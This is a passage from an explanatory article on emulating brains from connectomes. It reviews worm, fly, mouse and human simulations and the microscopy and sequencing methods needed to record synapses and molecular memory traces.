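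Unknown parameters are therefore enough to explain much of the failure so far. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, partly because the animal bends so much that software loses track of its cells. In another project, researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms without using the connectome. The networks' predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57, and on that trend, predicting 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

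The other explanation is that the models leave out chemistry that matters, perhaps inside the cells. Larson thinks simple neuron models are unlikely to be enough. However, the strongest evidence for missing chemistry concerns signals between cells. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also communicate through molecules that spread outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

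A model that includes neuropeptides can still fit the processor view, because neuropeptides are additional inputs to the cell. To find evidence for the small-computer view, researchers would have to measure each neuron's response to its inputs, including neuropeptides, and show that the response also depends on a lasting state inside the cell. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring the input-output function of every neuron in the worm, which would be a good start.

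### Predicting a fly's reflexes from its wiring

The fruit fly has hundreds of times more neurons than the worm, but models of it have been more successful. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons, using the same leaky integrate-and-fire model for each. The connectome supplied the number of synapses between each pair, and software predicted from the microscope images whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse.

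The model follows two equations, in which v is the voltage above rest and g is the synaptic input:

20 dv/dt = −v + g and 5 dg/dt = −g, with time in milliseconds.

Each spike through an excitatory synapse raises the synaptic input, g, by 0.275 millivolts. Because g fades faster than the membrane responds, the membrane voltage, v, rises by at most 16% of that, or 0.043 millivolts. A neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest, so it needs about 160 synapses to be active at almost the same moment. Whether a signal makes the next neuron fire therefore depends largely on the number of synapses carrying it.

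When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make this motor neuron fire, and tested the predictions by activating the cells in real flies with light. The model predicted that 11 types would, and activating 10 of them made the flies lift the proboscis. So did activating 4 of the other 95 types.

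The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 87% of them. The model's positive predictions are better evidence, because 10 of the 11 were correct even though only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding these 106.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron often has no effect. The model was therefore wrong about some inhibitory cells, which in a real fly probably act by quieting neurons that are already active. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, since blocking a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

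*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models motion vision with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. All neurons of a type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between two types share a strength per synapse, which leaves 734 unknown parameters. The researchers fitted these by training 50 copies of the model to detect motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies.

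When compared with 26 earlier studies, the trained models together correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and which cells detect motion. Predicting both properties well required both the measured wiring and the training. Models with the measured wiring but random parameters were good at predicting the preference for light or dark but poor at predicting the direction of motion. Trained models that included only which cell types connect did poorly on both.

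The 50 models also show that a connectome does not fully determine how each cell responds. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward motion. Some models reproduced this, some made the cells prefer downward motion, and others gave them no preference. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the wrong mechanisms performed almost as well as the right one. To choose between them, researchers need to measure how a few cells respond.

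These two projects are good evidence for the processor view of fast reflexes, since neither model contains gene expression or signalling chemistry. They are much weaker evidence about long-term memory. The weights in Shiu's model never change, and everything else in a simulated cell fades within a fraction of a second, so the simulated fly cannot remember anything for longer than that. The results also may not carry over to the human cortex. A single voltage is a reasonable approximation for many small neurons in the fly's visual system, but Lappalainen and colleagues had to divide one of the largest into many compartments.

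### Connecting the fly's wiring to a body

Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, so researchers can now connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. The results depend heavily on how they link the two.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into a controller that learns to move a fly's body. Success with a trained controller is weak evidence about the wiring, because training can compensate for almost any network. In another project, even a worm's connectome made a fly's body walk after the researchers trained software to translate the worm network's activity into movement. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) draws a similar conclusion about popular demonstrations of fly connectomes playing video games. The Beat Saber demonstration was overtrained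 on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons using Shiu's parameters, without training the model. They first tested 15 pathways whose function in flies is known, and seven passed every test. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input.

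Some of the failures had identifiable causes. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape, makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump muscle's motor neuron, or 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In a real fly, gap junctions carry most of the signal, but the connectome does not record them. When the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded. Some steering neurons had the expected effect only when the network had background activity for them to suppress.

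The model was also inaccurate in the mushroom body, where flies form memories of smells. An odour activates 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells there in a real fly, but it activated 68% in the model. The researchers corrected this by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15% of the value its synapse count implied. The number of synapses can therefore be a poor guide to their strength.

In its simulated body, the fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. With rewired connections it reached 18%, which suggested that the real wiring could navigate. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule steered the fly according to the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplied only one number, which set how strongly the fly turned towards the odour. The table gives the average number of sources, out of 32, that the rebuilt fly reached.

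| Source of the number | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Memory cells removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With the rule switched off, the fly with real wiring reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their rule computes the turn and that the experiment tests only the number the network supplies.

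Muñoz Arias also simulated the connectomes of a female and a male fly without such rules. In both simulations, sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and the legs resisted a push. Neither simulated fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay upright in the air. Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts are a poor substitute for synaptic strengths, that the models lack neuromodulation and most gap junctions, and that the simulated body may differ from a real one. All three explanations are compatible with the processor view.

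Minnick and colleagues also tried a form of learning. Whenever the fly smelled an odour during training, an artificial punishment signal weakened the active synapses between Kenyon cells and some of the neurons they drive. After six rounds, none of the 20 flies reached the odour, though all had done so before training. In the original network, punishment without the odour worked just as well, because the Kenyon cells were active anyway. Learning depended on the odour only after the correction to their activity.

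This shows that weakening a few thousand synapses can be enough to reverse a preference, at least in a model where a hand-written rule determines the simulated fly's turns. It does not show how a real fly keeps the memory, because the researchers supplied the learning rule and a computer stores the new weights indefinitely.

### Mouse and human brains

Models of mammal brains are based on far less of the real wiring. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that mouse models cover only regions of the brain, such as a column of the visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. The largest detailed mouse connectome covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. Modellers therefore use algorithms to infer most connections from statistics. Such a model can reproduce typical activity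 in the cortex, but it cannot contain what a particular mouse learned, because nobody measured that mouse's synapses.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, whereas real neurons have five to ten times as many. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. It showed that computers can run a network of that size, but it gives almost no evidence about whether simple model neurons are enough to emulate a brain.

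Schons guesses that a convincing emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. He estimates that a mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human emulation would cost tens of billions and arrive in the late 2040s, though the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic because researchers will combine data from many animals. A generic emulation could behave like a normal mouse regardless of where mice store their memories, so its success would not show whether the processor view or the small-computer view is correct.

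### What a scan would have to record

On the processor view, emulating a particular animal requires a scan that captures which neurons connect, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strong it is. Synapse size and number give only a rough estimate of strength, so the scan might also need to record receptors and other proteins. That would be true even if all memories are stored in synaptic weights, as most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 expected.

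Existing maps fall short of the required detail at the synapses that matter most for memory. When a fly learns about an odour, the output synapses of its Kenyon cells change. In the connectome that Minnick and colleagues used, software detected an average of 37 outgoing connections per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly's brain.

On the small-computer view, the scan must also record the molecular changes that store memories, which could take different forms. If neurons store facts as DNA methylation, the scan must read the methyl marks on each neuron's DNA. If they store facts in a molecular switch like the protein CaMKII, the scan must measure how many copies carry a phosphate, not just how many copies there are. The method used to preserve the brain would also have to leave those phosphates in place.

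Three methods can read different parts of this.

| Feature | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy | Single-cell sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes | Yes, in small volumes so far | No |
| Size of each synapse | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Gap junctions | Often missed | Possible with protein labels | No |
| Receptors and channels | Very little | The proteins that researchers choose to label | Only indirectly, through RNA |
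| RNA | No | Selected kinds, with suitable probes | Thousands of kinds |
| Methylation of individual DNA sites | No | No | Yes, with gaps |

Researchers have made nearly all existing connectomes with electron microscopy. They stain the brain with heavy metals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. The images show the shapes of cells but few of their molecules.

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a swelling polymer that enlarges it up to twentyfold, making synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. Dyes can then mark chosen proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report a resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace every neuron in a sample of mouse cortex. E11 Bio, a research organisation, also gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which makes the cells easier to trace. Expansion microscopy is the best candidate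 for the scan that the processor view requires, because it can record wiring and receptors together. It would also work for a version of the small-computer view in which a few known proteins hold the memory.

Sequencing reads far more molecules but usually loses the record of how neurons connect, because researchers normally separate the cells or their nuclei first, which tears off the axons and dendrites. Methylation is especially difficult to read in full because a neuron has only two copies of most DNA sites. If the process loses both copies of a site, researchers cannot read that site in that neuron.

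### Combining measurements on one brain

A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Schons puts the cost at more than $10 million, and the team was still checking the wiring. Expansion microscopy can add selected proteins to a wiring diagram, but nobody has done this for a whole mouse brain.

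Adding each neuron's methylation would be much harder. A nucleus 6 micrometres across, cut into sections 30 nanometres thick, ends up in 200 pieces, with its DNA cut in many places. Thicker sections, which expansion microscopy allows, would do less damage. Researchers could image such a section and then extract the DNA from each nucleus, but they would have to keep track of which nucleus belongs to which traced neuron. No one has done this across a whole brain.

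Cost is a bigger obstacle to mapping a human brain than data storage. Images of the whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes, and data on every CpG site in every neuron would take another 600 petabytes, adding only 0.03%. Mapping a connectome costs roughly $100 per neuron in small animals today, and researchers would have to cut that to around one cent to map a human connectome for about a billion dollars. Each dollar per neuron spent on molecular measurements would add $86 billion.

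A cheaper approach is to sequence neurons from other brains, estimate the typical properties of each cell type, and apply those values to the scanned brain. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure and molecules determine function in small animals, then applying those relationships to larger ones. This could supply the ion channels and time constants that current models lack. It cannot recover a memory stored in molecules, because averages from other animals lack information specific to the scanned animal.

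Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies to find out which details matter. Researchers could use trained animals to test which details store a memory. They could teach some flies to avoid an odour, scan them along with untrained flies, and build models from the wiring and synapses alone. If only the models of trained flies avoided the odour, synapses would be enough to store that memory. If the models did not differ, researchers could add receptors, then other proteins, RNA and methylation, and see which addition made the models of trained flies avoid the odour.
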